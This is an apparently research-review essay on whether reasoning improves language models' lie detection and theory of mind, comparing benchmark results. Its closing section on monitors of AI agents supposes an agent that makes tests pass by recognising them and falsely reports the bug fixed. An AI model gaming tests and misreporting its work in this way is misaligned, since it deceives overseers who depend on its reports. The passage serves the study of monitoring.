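Suppose half of a set of statements are lies, and a judge has one useful cue with a d-prime of 1. For example, the cue might be how far the story conflicts with the known facts. If the judge calls a statement a lie whenever the cue is above the midpoint between the averages for lies and truths, it will be right 69% of the time. Now suppose the judge averages this cue equally with k worthless ones, such as how often the speaker says "um" or how formal the wording is. If all the cues are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the d-prime of the average is:

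d′ = 1 / √(1 + k)

The worthless cues add noise, but they do not move the averages for lies and truths any further apart.

| Worthless cues | d-prime with equal weights | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy if each worthless cue gets a quarter of the useful cue's weight | Accuracy with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 60% | 68% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 57% | 66% | 69% |

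With eight worthless cues, the judge loses almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. It becomes worse at telling lies from truths, rather than just more or less inclined to call a statement a lie. A judge that weighted the cues correctly would ignore the worthless ones and lose none of its advantage, however many there were.

Long statements contain many such cues because almost every sentence has something to remark on. The speaker gives an exact time or a vague one, repeats a phrase, mentions the weather or leaves out a name. A model that works through the statement in order can write a plausible comment on each of these, about as long as its comment on a real contradiction. If the model then counts the suspicious signs, it gives them nearly equal weight. Counting could also shift its threshold for judging a statement deceptive, since a longer statement would collect more signs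 whether or not it was true.

Weighting all cues equally can reduce accuracy even when the extra cues are slightly useful. Adding a second independent cue with a d-prime of 0.2 would lower the judge's accuracy from 69% to 66% if both cues counted equally. With correct weights, accuracy would rise slightly. At equal weights, the second cue needs a d-prime of more than 0.41 to improve accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that models find a signal harder to detect when other text surrounds it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that two open-weight models gradually got worse at identifying harmful sentences as those sentences made up a smaller share of a long text, although the models still did fairly well with 50 to 100 harmful sentences. Some of the decline probably occurred because more harmless sentences mean more chances for false alarms. The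 study also tested openly offensive language, which is much easier to recognise than a lie.

Whether reasoning causes dilution depends on how the judge would have weighted the cues without it. A model that answers immediately also has to combine the cues, and it may weight them no better. In the grade-prediction task, Claude Opus 4 weighted the cues worse when it reasoned longer, while Qwen3-32B's predictions improved. Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that people already weight cues to lying fairly well, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for language models.

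## Does more reasoning help models infer what others believe and intend?

To call a false statement a lie, a judge must infer that the speaker knew it was false. This requires theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. Step-by-step reasoning ought to help, since a judge can work through what the speaker saw and when.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are in a kitchen with a pear in a red box. Anna leaves. Ben moves the pear to a blue box while Clara watches, and then Ben and Clara leave too. Later Ben privately tells Anna that the pear is in a green box. Anna believes him because she knows he left after her.

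| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pear? | Blue box | Ben put it there |
| Where does Anna think it is? | Green box | She trusts Ben |
| Where does Clara think Anna thinks it is? | Red box | Clara saw Anna leave before the move and did not hear Ben's claim |

If Anna now tells a friend that the pear is in the green box, she repeats Ben's false statement word for word, but only Ben has lied. A judge who knows where the pear is but not what each speaker believes cannot tell the lie from the mistake.

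*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, usually written HiToM, built from longer stories of this kind. Each story has five characters, and the hardest questions nest four beliefs ("Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the pear is?"). In half of the stories, characters make deceptive claims. The model is told in the prompt that characters tend to lie and that they trust anyone who left the room after them. HiToM therefore tests whether a model can follow the effects of a lie rather than spot the lie.

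### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong and colleagues, in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including desires and emotions. In each cell, the non-reasoning score comes first.

| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
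|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

The non-reasoning model scored higher than the reasoning model in every comparison on ToMATO, though once by only half a point, and lower in every comparison on ToMBench. The five comparisons on HiToM split three to two. Only the Qwen3 rows compare the same model with and without reasoning.

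o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3% at the highest, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Reasoning effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

Some reasoning still seemed better than none. A chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens, it scored 70.6%, well above its score in either of its usual modes. They concluded that models need a moderate amount of reasoning, adapted to the question.

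The chain-of-thought results also suggest a problem with the HiToM column. The scores for DeepSeek-V3 (69.4%) and Qwen3-32B (58.6%) are each exactly halfway between that model's scores with and without a chain of thought. HiToM has 600 distinct questions, according to *Decompose-ToM* (2025), and He and colleagues ran each one with two prompts, only one of which asked for step-by-step thinking. The "non-reasoning" scores therefore seem to average the results from both prompts. If so, Qwen3-32B improved steadily with more reasoning, from 52.5% with none to 64.7% with a chain of thought and 68.0% in its full reasoning mode.

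### Working backwards from the options

HiToM questions come with 15 possible answers. Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often went through the options trying to justify one, instead of working out the answer from the story. When they removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about five points, as expected when the answer is harder to guess.

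Having models reason before seeing the answer options also helped on HiToM, but not on the other two benchmarks. Many questions in those two are open-ended, such as why one child smiled at another, so a model that reasons without the options can reach a sensible answer that is not on the list.

### Were the long answers cut off?

A simpler explanation for most of the HiToM results may be the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens where they could. That is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, at four or five characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so the limit may have cut many of them off before R1 had chosen an option.

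The same explanation would fit o3's decline, since OpenAI's output limits normally count hidden reasoning, and a model at high effort would run out of tokens more often. It would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens helped, since that left room for an answer. Removing 15 options gives a model less to work through, so it would finish more often. Gong and colleagues do not report how many answers were incomplete, so we cannot tell how much of the decline would remain without them. Rerunning o3 with a much higher limit would show this.

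A tight limit on thinking tokens can make reasoning appear to hurt a model's accuracy when a larger budget would improve it. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that scored 68.9% without thinking on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. It scored lower with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens (61.6%) or about 2,000 (67.7%), but higher with 4,000 (72.3%) or 16,000 (76.0%).

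Cut-off answers explain the losses less convincingly on ToMATO than on HiToM, because R1 made fewer errors on ToMATO and they were spread more widely across response lengths. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's ToMATO score by 5.7 points. With the best token cap, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8%, about the same as without thinking. ToMATO is therefore better evidence than HiToM that reasoning can fail to help with theory of mind, though the losses are much smaller.

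### An early warning about deception

The idea that reasoning backfires on deceptive stories comes from the original HiToM paper (He et al.). HiToM reported that a chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy on stories with deception, and suggested that each extra step gave the deceptive information another chance to mislead the model. The results only partly fit this claim. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points for Guanaco, an open model, and by 1.7 for Claude Instant, but it was unchanged for GPT-4 and rose by 9.0 for GPT-3.5.

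Their sample prompt also instructed the model to think step by step but to "Provide the answer first, and then explain it." An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so the 2023 results provide little evidence about whether deceptive claims mislead a model's reasoning.

Gong and colleagues did find errors of this sort when they read models' reasoning. Sometimes a model treated a character's claim as fact, so if a character said the object was in a certain box, the model assumed it was there. A judge who makes this mistake cannot detect a lie. But they did not report how often it happened or whether it was more common in longer reasoning.

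### Assuming that others are mistaken

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, also varied reasoning effort. One of their tests, ParaphrasedToMi, asks where a character thinks an object is. In the false-belief questions, the character has missed something and is wrong about the location. In the true-belief questions, the character is right. These are o3-mini's results:

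| Effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini more often answered as if the character were mistaken, whether or not this was true, but its average accuracy hardly changed. The main change was in the model's bias toward that answer, and its ability to tell false beliefs from true ones does not seem to have fallen. If each error was a choice of the opposite answer, its d-prime for this distinction rose from about 0.7 to 2.0, although the 2.0 depends heavily on a single wrong answer out of 200.

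This tendency could matter a great deal in lie detection, because a judge who assumes the speaker missed something will mistake a lie for an honest error.

The larger o1 model leaned the same way at every setting. More reasoning effort reduced this leaning slightly and raised the model's average from 67.8% to 73.0%. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's average from 59.5% to 67.0%.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and assume that others know what they know. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, had models play a word game in which one player gives a teammate hints about secret keywords while an eavesdropper tries to work out the code. Most models predicted that the eavesdropper would crack the code on nearly every turn, though she did so only about half the time. They predicted this even for the first turn, when she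 could do no better than guess at random. A model that made this mistake when judging deception would take honest errors for lies, because it would assume the speaker knew the truth.

The older Llama 3.1-70B avoided that mistake and slightly outperformed both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on two related tests. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was also the strongest model in games with human players.

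### Newer models and altered stories

The best models now make so few errors on standard theory-of-mind stories that more reasoning can improve their results only slightly. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on a false-belief test at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Reasoning can make more of a difference when the stories are altered. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compared Claude with thinking on and off. Claude interpreted every story about lies and white lies correctly in both settings. But on 14 new variations of classic tests, it earned 71% of the available points with thinking on and 50% with it off.

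One variation comes close to the central question in judging a lie. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude said Jake believes the box contains shoes, even though Jake wrote the false label himself, but it corrected itself when asked why. With thinking on, it made no errors on stories of this type.

Thinking did not help when a story closely resembled a famous test. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it while he is out. De Haan and colleagues had changed the scene so that anyone who pictured it would see that the usual answer was wrong. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, much as models in the distractor experiments misapplied the birthday paradox. The gap between the two versions of Claude is a rough estimate because it is based on only 14 variations,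 some of them close copies of each other.

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. This is a small model, but the result suggests that reasoning could help a model detect lies by having it write down what the speaker knew before it decides what the statement was meant to do.

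### True statements that mislead

An engineer who knows that every test failed might report that "some of the tests failed". This is literally true, but most listeners would conclude that some had passed. To notice the deception, a judge has to see what the listener would infer.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such inferences in *Entertain, then Cancel* by varying how much a model reasoned while keeping its weights fixed. They set a limit of 8,192 tokens, four times the limit in Gong and colleagues' study. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 was 20.6 percentage points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" at high effort than at minimal effort.

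The researchers also stopped Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning and made it answer. It took "some" to mean "not all" 35.8% of the time at the start, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. The model often reached this ordinary reading early, then dropped it as it continued reasoning.

Thinking had the opposite effect on indirect answers, such as Mary's remark that her ex-boyfriend has had mononucleosis. With thinking, Qwen3-8B interpreted them 17.5 points more accurately on one set of questions, though a gain of 6.5 points on another set was not statistically significant. Thinking could therefore make the same model better at catching Mary's deception, which depends on context, and worse at catching the engineer's, which depends on the usual meaning of one word.

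None of Kou and colleagues' questions asked whether a speaker was being deceptive. Thinking also did not push every model toward the literal reading. It made DeepSeek-V4 more likely to take "some" to mean "not all", and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the direction of the effect depended on the question format.

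## What happens when language models reason before judging whether a text is deceptive?

Few experiments have directly tested how reasoning affects language models' judgments of deception, and most of those used models from 2024 or earlier. In these experiments, reasoning mainly changed how often small models called a text deceptive. There is also some evidence that it made them worse at telling lies from truths, mostly on texts with no facts to check.

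### A game show with two impostors

In the 1950s American television game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a long-distance swimmer or a champion driver, and the host read a signed statement of facts about that person. Four judges questioned the contestants and voted for the one they believed. The two impostors could lie, while the real person had to answer truthfully. But every wrong vote earned the contestants $250 to share, so even the real person wanted to mislead the judges, for instance with true but incomplete answers.

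Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, transcribed 150 of these games and asked language models to find the real person. They replaced the names with placeholders and swapped the contestants' numbers at random, so that a model could not answer from memory. The game suits this question well because a model has to pick one of three contestants, so becoming more trusting or more suspicious in general cannot raise or lower its accuracy.

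A random guess is right in 33.3% of games. These are the best results for each model when it answered a plain prompt and when the prompt added "Let's think step by step":

| | Plain prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29.3% (44 games) | 27.3% (41 games) |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3% (50 games) | 30.0% (45 games) |
| GPT-4 | 34.7% (52 games) | 32.0% (48 games) |

All three models did worse with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 got only four fewer games right. Someone guessing at random in 150 games would be right in about 39 to 61 of them 95% of the time, and every score in the table falls in that range. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence, because they read the same games and tended to make the same mistakes. If the models couldn't detect deception without step-by-step reasoning, then reasoning can't have made them worse at it.

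Hazra and Majumder suggest that the models reasoned about irrelevant or distracting parts of the conversation. This is plausible, given how Claude Opus 4 handled the counting questions about a cat and a dog, but they did not test it by removing the irrelevant parts to see whether accuracy recovered. When they sampled several chains of thought and took the most common answer, GPT-4 got 50 games right, the number expected from guessing.

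They had more success with a method that tells the model what to look for. GPT-4 goes through the conversation one exchange at a time and answers four questions about each:

- Does the answer agree with the signed statement, contradict it or neither?
- Is the answer ambiguous or oddly random?
- Is the contestant overconfident?
- Is the answer a half-truth?

GPT-4 then rereads the whole conversation with these labels attached and picks a contestant. Here too it reasons explicitly before giving a verdict, but on topics Hazra and Majumder chose in advance. GPT-4 got 39.3% of games right, compared with 41.3% for the human judges, who could also see and hear the contestants. Leaving out the half-truth question lowered accuracy by seven points, more than leaving out any other question.

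The method improves on the plain prompt by only seven games, from 52 to 59, and lucky guessing could still produce 59. The method may work, but 150 games are too few to tell.

One of GPT-4's failures shows how a rule about style can outweigh better evidence. The prompt included a hint that the real person tends to give short, incomplete answers and impostors detailed ones. In a game about a champion driver, GPT-4 noticed that the first contestant, an impostor, did not know what double-clutching was. It found this slightly suspicious but excused it, and ranked him first partly because he was "not overly detailed". All four judges picked the real driver, helped by his Southern accent, which the transcript did not convey.

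### Reasoning models and hotel reviews

Barkett and colleagues used a simpler task, in which models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. These are the results with a neutral prompt, which asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The last two columns include figures calculated from the published accuracy and truth bias.

| | Accuracy | Called truthful | Lies caught | d-prime |
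|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 67.0% | 57.5% | 59% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 94.5% | 10% | 1.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53% | 1.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% | 79.5% | 33% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 52.5% | 92.5% | 10% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 44% | 0.21 |

Reasoning seems to raise accuracy a great deal for OpenAI's models and lower it slightly for DeepSeek's. But o3's higher accuracy may come entirely from a better-placed threshold, because o3 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same average d-prime across the study's three prompts (1.04 and 1.06). GPT-4.1 flagged only 11 of the 200 reviews as fake, but 10 of those 11 were fake.

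R1 caught so few lies because it called far more reviews truthful than V3 did. But its d-prime was no lower than V3's with any of the prompts, and it averaged 0.47, compared with 0.12 for V3. The DeepSeek result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models worse at telling deceptive reviews from truthful ones. All these estimates are rough, especially GPT-4.1's, which depends on a single false alarm.

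The wording of the prompt affected how readily models called a text truthful as much as the choice of model did. When Barkett and colleagues warned that a text "might be deceptive or truthful", the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called truthful fell from 66.5% to 29.0%. The same warning raised R1's accuracy to 61.0% and lowered V3's to 50.5%. Without the warning, V3 had been more accurate than R1.

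Barkett and colleagues propose that reasoning slows a model down, which interrupts its tendency to assume honesty, but they acknowledge that their results are correlational. R1 and o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o3, do not fit the proposal. With the neutral prompt, o4-mini caught only 7% of lies, and with the warning it caught 8%. It reached 32% only when the prompt stated that half the reviews were deceptive.

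Because these are different models, something other than reasoning may be the cause. Even R1 and V3, which share a base model, were trained differently afterwards, which could have changed how readily each calls a text deceptive. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off would have been a cleaner test.

### The same model with its verdict first or last

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) provides the most informative data. It tested five models on seven collections of honest and deceptive texts in English and German. In one condition, the model gave its verdict, then a short reason and then a full explanation. In the other, it had to think step by step and write the explanation before the verdict, so the explanation could influence the verdict only in this second condition.

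The table averages the results over the seven collections, using the versions of the prompts without worked examples.

| | Lies caught, verdict first | Lies caught, reasoning first | Truths recognised, verdict first | Truths recognised, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 37% | 88% | 69% |
| Llama 8B | 19% | 57% | 89% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 92% | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
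| Llama 70B | 12% | 12% | 95% | 94% |

Reasoning before judging made the three smaller models much more likely to call a text deceptive and hardly affected the two larger ones. Mistral caught almost four times as many lies when it reasoned, but because it was calling nearly every text a lie. On one German collection, when it reasoned with worked examples, it identified every lie and none of the truthful texts, and still scored 57% because 57% of the texts were lies.

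If lies and truths were equally common, average accuracy would be between 52% and 56% for every model in both conditions. Reasoning first would lower it by about four points for Mistral and two for GPT-4o-mini, and change it by no more than a point for the others.

The instructions may explain part of the shift toward suspicion. The step-by-step prompt included instructions to analyse the text "for deception cues" and to include cues and contradictions in the explanation, but no instruction to look for signs of honesty. After listing suspicious details, a judge will find it harder to conclude that the author was honest. Similarly, among the students who judged filmed statements about a Friday night, those who cited more cues were also more likely to say "lie". A more balanced prompt might have moved the threshold less.

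### Where small models lost discrimination

These averages include collections on which the models were close to guessing, so they could hide a real loss elsewhere. One collection on which models did well consists of short opinions on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. People wrote some that they held and some that they did not. These are the results when the prompt also included labelled examples similar to the text in question:

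| | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, reasoning first | d-prime, verdict first | d-prime, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 69.4% | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| Llama 8B | 74.2% | 67.2% | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 55.1% | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 58.4% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Llama 70B | 62.8% | 68.0% | 1.15 | 1.31 |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case. When it reasoned before giving its verdict, it flagged 157 of 250 deceptive opinions, compared with 155 when it gave its verdict first. But the number of honest opinions it wrongly flagged, also out of 250, rose from 27 to 60. A change of threshold alone cannot explain why false accusations more than doubled while the number of lies caught barely changed. Llama 8B, given four randomly chosen examples, lost even more accuracy when it reasoned first, falling from 80.0% to 67.2%.

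This resembles the letter-string task, in which GPT-4o did well when it compared each new string with its examples and badly when it reasoned about rules. In both tasks, the prompt contains labelled examples that share a hard-to-describe pattern with the right answers. Without the examples, reasoning first lowered d-prime on the opinions by only 0.2 to 0.3 for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B.

The loss was much smaller on another collection, 1,434 true and false statements on subjects the writers chose. With similar examples in the prompt, reasoning before judging lowered d-prime by less than 0.2 for every model. People who invent a lie on any subject often say something plainly untrue, so a model can do fairly well by checking facts, but it has nothing to check in an opinion on the death penalty. The contrast fits the prediction that reasoning should do most harm on texts with nothing to check,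 though two collections are little evidence for a general rule.

Mistral again did worse than the others on these statements. Without examples, its d-prime fell from 1.47 to 0.76. This drop may overstate how much worse it got at telling lies from truths, because d-prime assumes that both vary equally in how suspicious they seem. If lies varied about 1.7 times as much as truths, a change in the model's threshold for calling a statement a lie could produce the same figures.

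A fall in accuracy can also mislead, by overstating how much worse a model has become at telling lies from truths. On the same statements without examples, reasoning before judging lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 69.4% to 62.3%, mainly because it made the model more likely to judge statements true, so that it caught 25% of lies instead of 41%. Its d-prime fell only from 1.60 to 1.38, a difference that could be due to chance.

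### Whether the models were detecting deception at all

Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that success on the opinions means models can detect deception. They suspect that models learn quirks of each collection, such as how its writers approached the task. To test this, they made three collections, called DEFABEL. For the first, German speakers wrote arguments for claims such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then said whether they believed the claim. An argument counts as deceptive if its author did not believe the claim, whether or not it is true. For the later two, in German and English, people also reported their beliefs before writing, in case arguing for a claim changed their minds.

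None of the usual linguistic signs of lying correlated significantly with deception in DEFABEL. Some did in the other collections, but only weakly and not always in the same direction. For example, higher scores on a measure of how authentic a text sounds correlated with honesty in opinions but with deception in personal stories. A small language model trained on the opinions classified 83% of them correctly, but similar models did little or no better than guessing on DEFABEL. The five models in the reasoning experiment also performed close to chance on DEFABEL, whether they gave their reasoning or their judgment first.

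If the signs of deception differ from one collection of texts to the next, reasoning from general knowledge about liars is little help. The drop in accuracy on the opinions would then mean that reasoning made small models worse at using patterns peculiar to that collection. For someone who wants to detect lies in general, that would matter less than the size of the drop suggests.

DEFABEL may also be an unusually hard test because all its writers were trying to persuade. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that liars and debaters may therefore write alike, and that lies with higher stakes could contain clearer signs of deception.

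The standard collection of hotel reviews, which Barkett and colleagues also used, has a similar problem. Miah, Anika and colleagues point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that its honest reviews come from travel websites and its fake ones from paid writers. A model could learn to recognise the source instead of the lie. Labelled examples similar to the text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these reviews from 58.5% to 74.5%. Labelled examples left its accuracy at about 64% on smartphone reviews whose honest and deceptive writers all owned the phone and came from the same website.

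### Trials, interviews and reviews

Miah and colleagues also compared reasoning before the verdict with reasoning after it, using two small models and labelled examples in the prompt. The texts were transcripts of 121 clips from courtroom trials, transcripts of 320 videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews.

| Accuracy | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
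|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trials | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of people | 56.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hotel reviews | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trials | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, descriptions of people | 53.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotel reviews | 59.7% | 61.6% |

Reasoning first was worse in five of the six comparisons, and the average loss across all six was 4.3 points. In another experiment in the same study, Miah and colleagues compared prompts that asked only for a verdict with prompts that asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation changed accuracy by up to 4.8 points in either direction, even though the explanation came after the verdict. Small changes in a prompt's wording can evidently have an effect of that size, so only the two losses on the trials are large enough to stand out.

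Those losses are 7.6 and 9.5 points, or roughly 9 and 11 clips. They come partly from a shift in the threshold for calling a clip deceptive. The published scores imply that Gemma was fairly similar in accuracy on honest and deceptive clips without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it got about nine in ten of one kind right and fewer than three in ten of the other. It also seems to have become worse at telling the two kinds apart, but 121 clips are too few to be sure.

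A model that reads a short clip of testimony from the trials doesn't have the other evidence it would need to check the names, times and places by reasoning. The labels are also imperfect because they rely on the outcome of the trial. If a jury convicted an innocent person, the collection would count that person's honest denial as a lie.

### What models give as their reasons

A model's explanations suggest how it could go wrong when it reasons. Velutharambath and colleagues grouped the reasons Mistral gave for its wrong judgments. When it judged a deceptive text to be honest, it often cited an honest tone, sincere emotion, a coherent story or accurate facts. When it judged an honest text to be deceptive, it most often cited a factual error. The prompt stated that an author can be sincerely mistaken and that intention matters more than accuracy, but Mistral mostly judged whether the text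 was plausible.

One author in DEFABEL argued that camels store fat in their humps, not water. This is correct, but the author did not believe it, so the text was deceptive. Mistral labeled it honest because the information was accurate. Another author sincerely argued that the humps store water. Mistral correctly labeled that text honest too, but on the false grounds that its explanation was accurate. So the model did not check facts reliably and sometimes accepted a confident claim as true.

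The explanations that Miah and colleagues collected relied heavily on how detailed a review was. Llama cited the presence or lack of specific detail for 1,091 hotel reviews, and its verdicts on those reviews were right 65% of the time. In a sample of 86, it labeled all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, but 13 of them were honest. It judged the other 19 honest because they were detailed, but 7 of them were fake. Detail can mislead because paid writers can invent it and real guests often write very little.

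Hazra and Majumder told GPT-4 that detailed answers suggest an impostor, because the real person in their game had a reason to say as little as possible. A rule such as "honest people give details" can therefore be right in one setting and wrong in another. In the descriptions of people, Llama cited vagueness 16 times and called the speaker deceptive each time, but it was wrong 11 times.

All of these explanations came after the verdict, so they may justify it without having caused it. They show which arguments a model readily produces. If the model writes the same arguments before the verdict, they can influence the verdict. Miah and colleagues found that when reasoning came first, it often listed signs of both honesty and deception before reaching a verdict, which left the basis for the verdict unclear.

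### Training a model to reason about lies

These same-model tests used prompts to make the models reason. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkDeception*, instead trained a model to reason about videos, where it could also use the speaker's face and voice. A larger model first wrote step-by-step analyses of 10,000 clips, using measurements of facial movements, emotion, pitch and speaking rate. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, sound and video, to imitate these analyses. It reasoned in a fixed order, starting with the words, then the face, the voice, and finally any conflict between them.

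The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each clip and received rewards for a correct verdict, the right format, accurate descriptions of the face and voice, and suitable remarks about conflicts. Training moved from easy cases toward lies whose only sign was a mismatch between words, face and voice.

| Stage of training | Average accuracy on four collections |
|---|---|
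| Original model | 49.2% |
| After imitating the analyses | 58.0% |
| After rewards for verdict and format only | 67.4% |
| After the full method | 73.8% |

Accuracy also rose on the two of the four collections that were not used in training, from 40.2% to 71.2% on courtroom trials and from 49.7% to 69.4% on clips from a television game about lying. So the model did not simply memorise quirks of its training collections. Three detectors trained on the same clips without written reasoning averaged between 61.6% and 63.6%, based on their scores on the individual collections.

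However, Song and colleagues did not train the same Qwen model on the same clips to give only a verdict, so the study does not show whether reasoning caused the gain. The three detectors without reasoning are different systems, so comparing Qwen with them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Training on verdicts alone can produce large improvements. When Miah and colleagues trained Llama on labelled hotel reviews, its accuracy reached 92.3%, compared with 52.4% for the untrained model given no examples. Gemma gained 14 points on the descriptions of people.

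One of the rewards makes it even harder to separate reasoning from labels. During training, the model gained a point for discussing a conflict between words, face and voice if the speaker was lying, and lost a point for doing so if the speaker was honest. This teaches it to write about conflict when it has already concluded that someone is lying. The written reasoning then partly restates the verdict, and the reward acts as a second training signal about which clips are lies. Removing this reward, which also removed its effect on the reasoning, lowered average accuracy by about three percentage points.

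The results show that a trained model can reason explicitly and still detect lies well. They also suggest that untrained models have trouble weighing the evidence, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other large models averaged between 47% and 53% on the same clips. Rewards for correct verdicts could teach a model how much weight to give each sign, which a prompt to think step by step does not do.

### The direct evidence compared

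| Study | Comparison | Effect | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and Majumder | GPT-4 with a plain prompt or step-by-step reasoning, 150 games | 34.7% fell to 32.0% | Nothing firm, because the difference is four games and both scores are near chance |
| Hazra and Majumder | GPT-4 with a plain prompt or four questions about each exchange | 34.7% rose to 39.3% | That the method deserves a larger test |
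| Barkett and colleagues | Reasoning models and different models without reasoning, 200 reviews | Large differences in truth bias, in both directions | Which model judges these reviews better, not whether reasoning is the cause |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Five models with the verdict before or after the reasoning | Small models became more suspicious and lost discrimination on opinions, while larger ones changed little | That reasoning first can harm some small models on some texts |
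| Miah and colleagues | Two small models with the verdict before or after the reasoning | Lower accuracy in five of six comparisons | That harm is likely on the trial clips, though they are few |
| Song and colleagues | One model before and after training to reason about video | 49.2% rose to 73.8% | That the training works, not that the reasoning is responsible |

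## Does a monitor judge AI agents better when it reasons longer or reads their reasoning?

In most of the experiments so far, the judges had only a person's statement to go on. A monitor that watches an AI agent often has more, because many agents write a chain of thought before they act. Suppose an agent repairing a program reports that it has found the bug and that every test now passes. In fact the bug is still there, and the tests pass because the code recognises them and returns the expected answers. The agent may have written in its chain of thought that it could not find the bug and would fake the results. The monitor would then have evidence, beyond the report itself, of what the agent believed when it wrote the report.

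The monitor's own reasoning cannot supply this kind of evidence, because it draws only on text the monitor has already read, such as the code and the report, and on the monitor's existing knowledge. Longer reasoning gives the monitor more computation, which may help it notice things, but adds no new information about this particular agent.

### What an ideal reader gains

An ideal monitor that immediately draws every valid conclusion from what it reads would gain nothing from reasoning longer. Reading the agent's chain of thought could make it more accurate and would never make it less accurate on average, because it could always ignore the chain of thought.

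This holds even when the agent's reasoning is misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are lying, and 15 of the liars write a long justification of their conduct in their chain of thought, compared with 8 of the 80 honest agents. A naive reader finds the justifications reassuring, but an ideal reader knows these rates and works out that an agent who writes one is lying 65% of the time (15 of 23). Without the chains of thought, the ideal reader's best policy is to call every agent honest, which is right 80% of the time. With them, it flags the 23 agents who justify themselves and is right 87% of the time.

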